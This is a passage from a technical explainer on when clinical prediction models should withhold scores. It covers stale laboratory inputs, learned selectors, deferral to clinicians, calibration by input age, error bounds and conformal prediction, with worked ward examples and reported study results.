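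If her pulse were 125, the distance would be 11.4 with a lactate of 1.4 and 11.8 with a lactate of 4.1. The detector would withhold the score in both cases because few ward patients have a pulse of 125. Very sick patients are unusual, so a detector that blocks unusual inputs can block the most important alerts.

The hospital can add the ages of the inputs to x, so that the detector also measures how rare those ages are. This works well for feed failures. If heart rates in the training data were on average one hour old, with a standard deviation of one hour, an age of 9 hours is extreme. The method works poorly for lactate on a ward where lactates are usually old. If they were on average 10 hours old, with a standard deviation of 6 hours, an age of 14 hours is common.

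### Selectors trained with the model

A neural network can learn when to abstain while it learns to predict. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, is the best-known design. It has one output for the prediction and a second, g, between 0 and 1, for whether to release it. The main part of its training objective is

Σ ℓᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ × [max(0, c − Σ gᵢ / N)]².

The training loss adds the selective risk to a penalty for coverage below a target c. Without the penalty, the network could lower its risk by withholding almost every prediction. A third output predicts every case, so that the network keeps learning from the cases it withholds. The developers discard that output after training.

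Such a selector can learn any pattern that accompanied errors in the training data. If the developers include the ages of the inputs and the training records contain many old lactate results, g can learn to decrease as a lactate result ages. Without the ages, it treats the patient's two scores identically. It also has the same problem with rare outcomes, because the easiest way to reduce selective risk is to withhold the scores of the sickest patients.

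A learned selector can pick up the wrong pattern from its training data. For example, Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, built systems that read a synthetic hospital note and decide whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of a treatment. One system used BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical text, with an extra output that learned to predict whether the note contained the necessary evidence. The training set paired each intact note with copies that were supposed to lack the evidence, but every copy contained words announcing that something was missing.

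The selector learned to detect notices that information had been omitted. When Andrew added such a notice to notes and changed nothing else, the share of notes the system answered fell from 100% to 3.4%. When Andrew removed the evidence from 81 test notes without adding a notice, the system abstained on none of them, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. Removing the evidence also reordered the events in some notes, but Andrew found that this did not explain the drop.

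A ward selector could fail in the same way. If its developers train it on records in which an unavailable lactate appears as an empty cell, it will learn to abstain when the cell is empty. If an earlier result of 1.4 is carried forward instead, the cell is filled and the selector can't detect that a current lactate is missing.

Learned selectors also need auditing because a dishonest operator can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people a service while its overall accuracy stays high. Rabanser shows this and proposes calibration audits as part of the defence. An operator can't hide this kind of manipulation in a published rule that the model abstains when its inputs are more than 6 hours old.

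### Learning to defer

Withholding a doubtful score helps only if somebody else can judge the case better. Learning to defer therefore estimates the clinician's errors as well as the model's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag gave a training method with firmer mathematical guarantees in 2020. In its simplest form, the system defers when

e_M(x) > e_C(x) + k,

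where e_M and e_C are the expected errors of the model and the clinician on case x, and k is the cost of the clinician's time on the same scale.

Suppose that not raising an alert was wrong for 7% of past patients with scores near the ward patient's. Doctors who reviewed similar charts from this group missed a deterioration in 5% of the patients they reviewed, and the burden of a review is counted as 3 percentage points of error. Since 7 is less than 5 + 3, the system makes the decision itself instead of referring the patient to a doctor.

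CoDoC, which researchers at Google and their partners published in 2023, learns a rule of this kind without retraining the model. It uses the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome from each past case to find the range of scores in which the clinician does better than the model. On mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians.

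The method suits mammography much better than ward monitoring. A radiologist and a model judge the same image, which doesn't go out of date during the reading. On a ward, a doctor working at a desk has the same midnight lactate as the model, although she can read its timestamp. She gets new information if she goes to the bedside, and her advantage over the model is then probably greatest when the model's inputs are oldest. A rule that receives only the score can't adjust for the age of the inputs. Hospitals also seldom record what a doctor would have predicted for a patient who triggered no alert, so e_C is hard to estimate.

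### How often a new measurement would change the alert

The predicted distribution of the patient's current lactate provides another way to bring age into the decision. After 14 hours, the drift model gave a mean of 1.73, a standard deviation of 0.79 and a 16% chance of a value above 2.5. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 possible current lactates from that distribution.
2. Run the ward model on each, leaving her other inputs unchanged.
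3. Average the 1,000 risks and note whether the average reaches the alert threshold.
4. Count how many of the separate risks would lead to the opposite decision.

The earlier drift example assumed risks of 7% and 30%. Suppose instead that patients like her have a 4% risk of deteriorating if their lactate is 2.5 or below and a 22% risk if it is higher. The average is 0.836 × 4% + 0.164 × 22%, or 7.0%. The system does not issue an alert, and this time an age-aware model would not either, since her average risk really is 7%. But about 164 of the 1,000 draws give a risk of 22%, so there is a 16% chance that a new blood test would trigger an alert. If the hospital withholds scores when this chance exceeds 10%, it will withhold hers.

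The table compares this selector with a 6-hour age limit for four patients. All have a 14-hour-old lactate of 1.4 and differ only in their other findings.

| Risk if lactate is normal / raised | Average risk | Current decision | Chance that a new lactate changes it | Age limit | Decision-change limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 6% | 1.8% | Silence | 0% | Withhold | Release |
| 4% / 22% | 7.0% | Silence | 16% | Withhold | Withhold |
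| 7% / 30% | 10.8% | Alert | 84% | Withhold | Withhold |
| 35% / 60% | 39% | Alert | 0% | Withhold | Release |

The age limit withholds all four scores. The decision-change limit releases the first and last because no lactate result would change what the system does for those patients.

The difference in coverage could be large. Suppose 700 of 1,000 inpatients have no lactate result from the past 6 hours, and a new one could plausibly change the decision for 90 of them. The model would abstain for all 700 under the age limit, leaving 30% coverage, but only for the 90 under the decision-change limit, leaving 91%.

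A decision-change limit sets a separate age limit for each patient. For the ward patient, a decision-change limit of 10% is equivalent to an age limit of about 5 hours 45 minutes. If the midnight value had been 2.3, the chance of a value above 2.5 would have reached 25% after an hour, so the equivalent age limit would have been much shorter.

The chance that a new test would change the decision is still only a rough guide to whether the test is worthwhile. With the losses used earlier, 9 for a missed deterioration and 1 for a false alert, a new lactate would reduce the ward patient's expected loss by 0.164 × (9 × 0.22 − 0.78), or 0.20. The reduction is only slightly larger for the patient in the third row, at 0.25, even though the decision is five times as likely to change, because most of those changes would only cancel an alert. A hospital that can agree on the losses could withhold a score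 whenever the expected reduction exceeds the burden of a blood test.

The calculation is only as accurate as the distribution it uses, which depends on why there is no newer result. In the earlier example, the chance of a raised lactate was 5% if doctors had chosen not to repeat the test, so the selector would release the patient's score. If the link to the laboratory had failed, the chance was 16%, and the selector would withhold the score. An age limit would withhold it in both cases. To use the calculation, someone has to tell the software which case applies.

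The method works most cleanly with a model that ignores the ages of its inputs. If the software gives an age-aware model each drawn lactate as a new measurement, the model may raise the risk simply because a doctor seems to have ordered a test. If the software enters the value as 14 hours old, the model will discount it. When several inputs are stale, the software also has to draw their values together, because lactate and creatinine often rise in the same patients.

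An age limit is simpler to build and easier to audit, since checking it takes one subtraction. The decision-change calculation requires a drift rate estimated from repeated measurements, and informative observation can bias that rate. Its output can still be easy to understand. If only one input is stale, the software can skip the random draws, find the lactate at which the risk reaches 10%, and display "a lactate above 2.5 would trigger an alert; estimated chance 16%". It would be sensible to use age limits for vital signs, because a long gap usually means a fault, and the calculation for laboratory tests, because a short age limit would block most scores.

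### Selectors under dataset shift

A selector that works on familiar data may fail when the data change. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested this on 6,746 images of the digestive tract, 39% of them abnormal. The team trained five versions of one network and ranked cases by the entropy of the average prediction. In one test, they split the images at random. In the other, they trained on 837 images with the same pixel dimensions and tested on 5,909 with other dimensions, as a stand-in for a change of equipment.

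| | Random split | Different image sizes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.723 |
| Accuracy at full coverage | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy at 25% coverage | 100% | 85.2% |
| Mean entropy of correct predictions | 0.095 | 0.290 |
| Mean entropy of wrong predictions | 0.509 | 0.406 |

Abstention still helped after the shift, but the selector was much weaker. The model was less confident than before in its correct predictions and more confident in its wrong ones. The published rank correlation of 0.30 implies that a wrong prediction had higher entropy than a correct one in only about 65% of pairs. A hospital that had set its cutoff on the random split would probably withhold more images than planned and still release a larger share of the errors.

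The ensemble added little. The area under the accuracy–coverage curve, where higher is better, was 0.786 with the entropy of five models and 0.779 with the confidence of one. The type of finding made a bigger difference. Mean entropy was 0.54 for the mildest ulcerative colitis, which even experts grade inconsistently, and 0.08 for severe inflammation of the oesophagus. The selector therefore sent experts the images that are hard to interpret.

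Image size cannot explain the whole drop in performance. The shifted models had far fewer training images, and image size may be linked to the device or body part. The team ran a similar test on a separate set of throat images. The most confident quarter of cases were all correct, but that quarter was only about 18 of the 73 test patients.

A change of equipment is also a relatively easy test for an entropy selector because it alters the image the network receives, which can change the network's confidence. Carrying forward an old lactate value, by contrast, puts an ordinary number in place of the unknown current one. Andrew's notes with silently removed evidence are closer to that problem, and the trained selector did not respond to the removals at all.

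### Language models that read the record

A language model given "lactate 1.4, collected 00:00" and the current time has the information it needs to calculate the result's age. Tests of medical language models have mostly examined whether the models abstain when information is missing, and much less often when it is old.

One way to estimate a language model's confidence is to read the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When to Abstain* by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice medical questions. They had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not provide those probabilities. Another way is to ask the model to state its confidence, as Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) did in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. Andrew instead put each question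 to a general-purpose language model up to three more times in different words. The system abstained if fewer than half of the answers matched the original answer, or if the passage the model quoted as evidence wasn't in the note.

Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of these figures depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. A cutoff that works for questions about heart disease may therefore be wrong for questions about infections.

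Machcha and colleagues tested how models handle incomplete information by having GPT-4.1-mini remove key details from exam questions and adding an option to abstain. Human annotators judged abstention to be the right choice in 78% of the altered questions they reviewed, but the models chose it in only 13% of those cases. Offering the option raised the models' uncertainty more than removing the details did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and a "thinking" mode slightly reduced abstention.

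When the models abstained, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, which Machcha and colleagues take as a sign that unnecessary abstention was rare. But abstaining at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The percentages would fit a sample of just 49 questions with 7 abstentions, so the gap may be chance. Either way, there is no sign that the models abstained on the right questions.

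Cocchieri and colleagues removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions, added "I abstain" as an option, and presented abstaining as a decision with consequences for safety. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

Newer models often choose different actions when given the same evidence. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra 50 synthetic cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. They did not mention in the instructions how much evidence was missing. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases both with three-quarters of the evidence and with all of it. Qwen asked for more information in 80%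 of cases with a quarter of the evidence and in 50% with all of it, when there was nothing left to ask for.

Qwen also took a version of the test in which it could only diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses and abstained 63 times, for a coverage of 68.5% and a selective risk of 23%. Letting it ask or defer instead lowered coverage to 54%, but the share of all cases with a wrong diagnosis fell by only one percentage point. The published changes imply that selective risk rose to about 28%. Qwen avoided 14 of its original 32 errors but lost 43 of its original 105 correct diagnoses.

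The item Qwen asked for was not clearly more useful than a random one. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after receiving the item it chose, compared with 57% after a random item, but those diagnoses were correct 65% and 67% of the time, respectively. The cases were synthetic and GPT ran with its reasoning switched off, so the models might rank differently in another setting.

These tests remove evidence, whereas an old lactate result is evidence that is present but possibly wrong. Research on outdated information comes mostly from outside medicine. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to abandon answers they had previously got right. *Chronofy* (2026), which proposes a way to score the freshness of retrieved facts, notes that a model can be confidently wrong about a plausible fact that has gone out of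 date. The *STALE* (2026) benchmark tests whether language model agents recognise that their stored memories no longer apply. To build it, the researchers had a model estimate the latest date at which each fact would still plausibly hold.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that the medical benchmark TIMER-Eval tests whether answers respect the order of events and identify trends correctly, but does not explicitly test whether a model recognises that a later record replaces an earlier one. A correct final answer does not show that the model recognised this either. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), five systems with access to complete records reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 78% of patient histories, but 89% of the histories contained at least one clinically unacceptable decision along the way, judged by what was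 knowable at the time.

Errors of this kind are hard to catch if the model doesn't flag them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that language models grading medical answers used the option to abstain differently from physicians. When a grader gives a wrong mark instead of abstaining, nothing in its output indicates that a physician should check it.

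Explicit notices strongly affect language models. Ahmed and colleagues found that stating when old evidence stops applying helped the larger models. In Andrew's study, the general-purpose model answered 76% of the intact notes and 28% of the same notes after their evidence was removed without notice. In a different set of notes, adding a notice of omission cut the share it answered from 59% to zero. For the ward patient, it would therefore be safer to have ordinary software calculate the input's age and write "collected 14 hours ago, past its 6-hour shelf life" than to leave the calculation to the model.

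The drop to zero is also a reason for caution, because Andrew had left the text of those notes unchanged, so the wording that answered the question may still have been there. A language model that receives a notice about the lactate might likewise abstain on every patient with an old result, including those for whom lactate makes no difference. It would then do the same thing as a simple limit on the result's age, but with more computation.

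Software that writes such notices also has to find the latest value. In an example from *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), an agent searched a patient's record for breathing rates under the standard code and reported that there were none that day. The record contained a breathing rate of 21 from 02:00, but the hospital data used a local code. An abstention based on that search would have looked justified even though the value was in the record.

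## Calibration and error guarantees when inputs are old or shifted

Most selectors compare a number, such as the estimated chance of an error, with a cutoff. A hospital can release the most reliable 75% of its scores as long as this number ranks the cases correctly, but it needs correct probabilities to apply Chow's rule, which weighs the chance of an error against the penalty for abstaining.

### Ranking and probability

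A model can be calibrated without ranking its predictions by risk of error, and it can rank them correctly without being calibrated. The four bands of 250 predictions used earlier had error rates of 2%, 6%, 12% and 20%. A model that estimated every rate at half its true value would still put the bands in the right order, though it would understate the risk in each. If a model instead gave every prediction the overall average of 10%, it would be calibrated but couldn't identify which predictions were more likely to be wrong.

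| Band | Actual error rate | Halving model's estimate | Averaging model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Second | 6% | 3% | 10% |
| Third | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Last | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The halving model ranks the bands in the right order, so a hospital that releases the best 750 predictions gets a selective risk of 6.7%, the same as with correct estimates. But applying Chow's rule to the model's estimates leads to the wrong decision. With an abstention cost of 0.15, the hospital should withhold the last band, for a total cost of 87.5. The model estimates that band's error rate at only 10%, so the system releases everything, at a total cost of 100.

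The averaging model gives every prediction a 10% chance of being wrong. It is perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 1,000 predictions are wrong, but it cannot rank them by their risk of error. If the hospital uses this model to choose which 750 predictions to release, it can expect about 10% of them to be wrong.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that a confidence cutoff only requires scores that rank predictions coherently. They used the network's highest output probability as its confidence score, although some researchers had objected to treating such outputs as probabilities. At 60% coverage on the ImageNet photograph collection, the error rate was 10%, compared with more than 20% for a rival method that measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

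Recalibrating all scores with a single function can correct a model that halves every risk, but it can't rank cases when the model gives them all the same average risk. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, earlier studies disagreed about whether calibration improves abstention, and the answer depends on the type of calibration. In its experiments, only methods that used information about each case beyond its score appreciably improved the ranking. The age of the inputs is one example of such information.

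### How pooled calibration hides stale inputs

Suppose the ward model predicts a 10% risk for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have stale inputs.

| Inputs | Patients | Predicted risk | Deteriorated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 900 | 10% | 72 | 8% |
| Stale | 100 | 10% | 28 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

A calibration check on all 1,000 patients would find no error, because the model slightly overestimates risk in the large group and badly underestimates it in the small group. This can easily happen when developers fit a model to a mixture of fresh and stale records without including each record's age as an input.

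Because of the hidden error, the system makes the wrong decision for every patient. With the losses used earlier (9 for a missed deterioration, 1 for a false alert and 0.8 for an abstention), the best choice at a risk of 10% is to abstain, so the system would withhold all 1,000 scores. At the true risks, it should issue no alerts in the fresh group and alert for every patient in the stale group, because each choice has an expected loss of 0.72 per patient, below the 0.8 for abstaining. This would reduce the total expected loss from 800 to 720.

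Calibration can also change once the hospital starts to abstain. If an age limit withholds the 100 stale scores, the remaining patients have a predicted risk of 10% and an observed risk of 8%, so the model now overestimates risk on average, although its average was exact before the limit. A selector that uses only the predicted risk cannot have this effect, because it treats all patients with the same score alike. With any other selector, the hospital has to check calibration again on the released cases.

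*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) presents a method for training a selector that aims to make predictions calibrated on the released cases, with a constraint on coverage. The method doesn't change the prediction model, so a hospital could use such a method with a model it has bought and can't retrain. It also includes a version for data that may shift after training.

Results also need checking separately by outcome. If a model predicts a 2% risk for each of 1,000 inpatients and 20 of them deteriorate, its calibration is perfect, but it was 98% confident in the wrong answer for all 20. When the outcome is rare, such errors barely change an average over all patients. Still, large errors among the patients who deteriorated don't prove miscalibration, because even a good model seldom gives a rare event a probability near 100%. A more informative measure is the number of patients in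 each band of input age who deteriorated after the model gave them a low-risk score instead of abstaining.

### Recalibration by age band

Once the hospital knows the observed risk in each band, it can correct each band separately. The simplest method multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by a factor for the band:

factor = observed odds / predicted odds.

A 10% risk has odds of 0.111. The observed odds are 0.087 in the fresh band and 0.389 in the stale band, so the correction factors are 0.78 and 3.5, respectively. Unlike a single function for all patients, this correction can change how patients rank. A patient with fresh inputs and a score of 12% falls to 9.6%, while one with stale inputs and a score of 5% rises to 15.6%.

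The factor for the stale band is imprecise because it is based on 28 events. The 95% confidence interval for the observed risk runs from about 20% to 37%, which corresponds to factors of roughly 2.3 to 5.4. Narrower bands, such as 6 to 12 hours and 12 to 24 hours, would follow the change in risk more closely but contain even fewer events. Applying one factor to the whole band also assumes that old inputs distort the odds by the same factor for low and high scores. With more data, analysts can fit a curve for each band instead.

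A band defined by age alone mixes patients whose inputs are old for different reasons. In the earlier example, the ward patient's risk was 8.2% if doctors had chosen not to repeat her lactate, and 10.8% if the link to the laboratory had failed. A hospital that fits its factors in ordinary weeks, when most gaps reflect doctors' choices, would correct her 7% to about 8.2%. If the link failed, she would get the same 8.2% and no alert, although her risk would be above the threshold. The hospital therefore needs a separate band for each cause, such as "no newer test ordered" and "laboratory feed down".

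Even a correction fitted to the right cause may be incomplete, as recalibration was in Pike's simulated outage.

### When abstention makes performance worse

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested whether withholding uncertain predictions improves performance on intensive care data. They trained models on 7,841 pairs of patient records and chest X-rays from the same Boston hospital. Each model estimated the probability of each of 25 conditions. Their frequency in the training data ranged from 6% (certain upper respiratory diseases) to 45% (fluid and electrolyte disorders).

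The study compared a model that used only the record, a model that used only the X-ray, and three that combined the two. The selector withheld the predictions with the highest entropy. The study then calculated AUROC on the remaining cases at a range of cutoffs and summarised the results as a "selective AUROC". This should be higher than the ordinary AUROC if the selector withholds the less reliable predictions.

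| Model | Inputs | AUROC, all cases | Selective AUROC | Calibration error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Record | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-34 | X-ray | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| MedFuse | Both | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| DrFuse | Both | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5 |
| MeTra | Both | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3 |

It was lower for all five models. Combining the record and the X-ray improved the ranking of patients but did not make abstention effective. The results for single conditions vary much more than these averages. The table gives four of these results for MedFuse, the model with the highest AUROC.

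| Condition | Share of patients | AUROC, all cases | Selective AUROC | Overall calibration error | Calibration error among patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 | 4.5 | 24 |
| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.817 | 0.872 | 2.1 | 25 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 | 1.2 | 47 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 0.9 | 51 |

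For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, abstention reduced the model's ranking performance from among the best to only slightly better than chance. A hospital that looked only at overall calibration would have expected the opposite, because that condition had the smallest calibration error of the four. In the published figures for the full set of 25 conditions, selective AUROC was higher than ordinary AUROC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients, but for only one of the 16 rarer ones.

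Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to miscalibration that depends on the outcome. Averaged over the conditions, MedFuse's calibration error was 49 percentage points among patients with the condition and 9 among those without it. In all three combined models, a larger error among patients with a condition correlated with worse abstention performance. In their account, the models are too confident when they are wrong about rare conditions and too uncertain when they are right, so the selector tends to keep wrong predictions and reject correct ones.

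The correlation is convincing, but the explanation is less so. The team calculated error separately for patients with and without each condition, and even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large error among patients with a rare condition. Rarity alone could therefore produce both the large error and the poor selective AUROC. As in the earlier ward example, this kind of selector mostly withholds predictions for the highest-risk patients, so the true cases that remain look like healthy patients. The team acknowledges that selective AUROC collapses at strict cutoffs, where hardly any true cases remain, and that the experiments do not establish why combining data sources leads to miscalibration.

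The attempted fixes also suggest that overall calibration is not the main problem. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method with one adjustable number, left MedFuse's selective AUROC at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, even though the overall calibration error more than doubled, to 4.9 points. The extra weight probably helped by raising the predicted risks for rare conditions, so the most uncertain predictions were no longer simply those for the sickest patients. The gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

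Under either explanation, good overall calibration does not make entropy a safe selector for rare outcomes. All the tests used data similar to the models' training data, so they do not show how much worse the results would be with old inputs.

### Training a model to express doubt

Another approach is to change how a model learns its uncertainty. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for language models that predict an outcome, such as death within seven days of discharge, from a hospital note. They trained the language model on the task, then froze it and trained a group of small classifiers on its internal summary of each note. They added two terms to the training objective to shape the uncertainty.

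The first term applies to individual patients. If a is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and u is its entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is

−(1 − a) log u − a log(1 − u).

The first term is large when the model was confident but wrong. The second term compares each patient with the training patients whose notes are most similar. If 30% of them died, it pulls the prediction towards 30%, and it pulls harder when their outcomes are more evenly mixed.

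The table shows the results for one of the language models, BioGPT. Lower is better for both measures.

| Outcome | Brier score, before / after | AURC, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 0.032 / 0.015 | 0.008 / 0.002 |
| Death within 30 days | 0.064 / 0.038 | 0.024 / 0.009 |
| Death in hospital | 0.044 / 0.029 | 0.015 / 0.011 |

CURA also beat an ensemble of separately trained models, which had a Brier score of 0.029 for death within seven days. Most of the improvement came from the term for individual patients, which lowered the Brier score to 0.019 on its own.

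The improved probabilities are still poor. Only 0.88% of patients died within seven days, so giving every patient a risk of 0.88% would produce a Brier score of 0.009 (0.0088 × 0.9912), which is better than CURA's 0.015. The training objective gives extra weight to the rare deaths, which probably inflates all the predicted risks, and CURA seems to correct only part of this inflation. CURA's ranking of cases is more useful than its probabilities, so CURA suits a confidence cutoff better than Chow's rule.

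Wang and colleagues also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the outcome for whom both the predicted risk and the uncertainty (entropy) were below 0.1. An entropy below 0.1 requires a risk below about 1.3%, so in effect the measure counts the patients who died after a prediction that low. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. The measure would be useful on a ward, but a model can score well on it by overestimating everyone's risk.

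The CURA study used past notes from one hospital, and its main tests did not include old or shifted inputs. CURA's comparison with similar patients could do harm if the notes did not show how old the results were. A patient with a 14-hour-old lactate of 1.4 would then look most like patients with a new lactate of 1.4, and the training would pull her predicted risk towards theirs.

### A bound on selective risk

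Better uncertainty makes errors less common without limiting how many there will be. In their 2017 paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv also gave a procedure for choosing a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate:

1. Collect past cases that played no part in training and whose outcomes are known, and sort them by confidence.
2. Choose a cutoff and count the errors e among the n cases it would release.
3. Calculate b, the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
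4. If b is below the target, try a looser cutoff, and otherwise a stricter one. Halve the search range each time.

The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true error rate is b, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so b = 1 − δ^(1/n). The table uses δ = 5%.

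| Released cases | Errors | Upper bound on selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 2.1% |

Sixty cases without an error certify only that the risk is below about 5%. Certifying a risk below 1% takes about 300 error-free cases. These figures apply to a single cutoff chosen in advance. Searching through ten cutoffs requires dividing δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, among them, which raises the requirement for 1% to 528 error-free cases.

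On photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the test error stayed below the guaranteed bound for all six target risks. With about 5,000 labelled images, a target risk of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, the procedure released predictions for 79% of the test images, and 0.92% of those predictions were wrong.

On a ward, a low bound on the error rate can be meaningless. If 2% of patients deteriorate, a system that never alerts has an error rate of 2%, which meets a limit of 5%, and it has a 30% chance of making no errors on 60 random patients. The hospital should instead bound the share of deteriorating patients who receive a released low-risk score. The same formula applies, but n counts only patients who deteriorated. To certify a share below 5%, the hospital would need 59 such patients, none of whom received a released low-risk score.

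### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. The system returns a set of possible outcomes, and the set contains the actual outcome with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside n patients with known outcomes who played no part in training.
2. Give each a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so that surprising outcomes score high.
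3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score does not exceed the cutoff.

If the new patient resembles the earlier ones, her score is equally likely to fall at any position among theirs, so the chance that it falls at or below the cutoff is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although poor probabilities make the sets less informative.

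Suppose the hospital sets aside 999 ward patients, 20 of whom deteriorated, and chooses α = 5%. The cutoff is the 950th score. If that score is 0.20, the set includes "stable" for patients with a predicted risk of up to 20% and "deteriorates" for those at 80% or more. The ward patient has a predicted risk of 7%, so the set contains only "stable". Since hardly anyone has a predicted risk of 80% or more, the sets leave out the true outcome for nearly every patient who deteriorates. The guarantee still holds because these patients make up only 2% of all patients.

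A separate cutoff for each outcome solves this problem. With 20 deteriorating patients and α = 10%, the cutoff for "deteriorates" is the 19th lowest of their 20 scores. If that score is 0.96, every patient with a predicted risk of at least 4% has "deteriorates" in her set. The ward patient's set then contains both outcomes, which amounts to an abstention. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 deteriorating patients, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if every patient's set includes "deteriorates".

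*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on microscope slides and can be added to different image models. A journal version appeared in June 2026, according to Vanderbilt Health. TRUECAM first estimates how far a slide is from the training data and discards ambiguous parts of the image, then uses conformal prediction to return one cancer type or both. Returning both counts as an abstention.

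In the preprint's tests on an older image model, TRUECAM lowered the error rate by 72% with a 95% guarantee and by 94% with a 99% guarantee. With the 95% guarantee, it abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than 4, compared with 14 for the original model. The published accuracy implies a test group of about 90, so roughly one patient in six got no answer. Some of the gain came from better predictions, since the method for measuring distance from the training data had raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5% before any abstention.

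Zhang and colleagues include the distance check partly because the conformal guarantee depends on new patients resembling the earlier ones. They tested it by mixing lung slides with an equal number from other cancers. The original models often labelled the other slides as one of the two lung cancers. TRUECAM detected them before making a prediction and kept the same error rate as on lung slides alone. However, a distance check that ignores the age of its inputs would pass a carried-forward lactate of 1.4, because the value doesn't look unusual the way a slide from another organ does.

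### How a feed failure breaks the guarantees

Both guarantees hold only if new cases come from the same population as the validation cases. The risk bound requires every case to be an independent draw from one distribution. Conformal prediction requires a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. A feed failure violates both conditions because every patient's inputs start going out of date at the same moment.

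Suppose the ward system releases a silent result, meaning no alert, for 1,000 validation patients. Of these, 900 have fresh inputs and 9 of them deteriorate (1%), while 100 have stale inputs and 4 of them deteriorate (4%). The 13 errors give a certified upper bound of 2.1% on the risk among silent results. If the feeds then stop, every patient's inputs are stale after a few hours, and the risk rises to about 4%, nearly twice the certified bound.

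Monitoring coverage will not detect this if the selector uses only the predicted risk and the software carries the last values forward, because the system continues to release the same share of scores. The conformal sets can also look more certain than they should. In the example with separate cutoffs, a patient with a predicted risk of 2% gets a set containing only "stable". If her condition worsens after the feed fails, current inputs might raise her predicted risk above 4% and trigger an abstention, but with frozen inputs it stays at 2%.

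### Repairs and their limits

One option is to give each age band its own guarantee, which holds even if the share of stale inputs changes. Each band then needs its own validation cases. If four bands split a 5% chance of a wrong bound equally, certifying a risk of at most 1% takes 437 error-free cases in each band. The cases must also be independent, and sixty hourly scores from three patients are closer to three cases than to sixty. Similarly, a four-hour failure may affect 1,000 patients, but it is one failure, and the next may stop a different feed.

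Reweighting makes better use of the data by counting validation cases according to how common they are now. The weight for a band is

w = current share of the band / its share in the validation data.

If the stale share rises from 10% to 100%, each stale case gets a weight of 10 and each fresh case a weight of 0. The weighted error rate is then the correct 4%, but it is estimated from only the 100 stale cases. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures the loss of precision. If the stale share rises only to 50%, the 1,000 validation cases give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

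Reweighting cannot correct for input ages that never occurred in the validation data, such as nine-hour-old heart rates on a ward that normally updates them hourly. It also assumes that patients in each input-age band have the same risk as before. If most stale lactates in the validation data were old because doctors chose not to retest, the weighted estimate will be too low during a failure.

Online adjustment avoids assumptions about the new population by learning from errors as they occur. In conformal prediction, a common rule changes α after each outcome:

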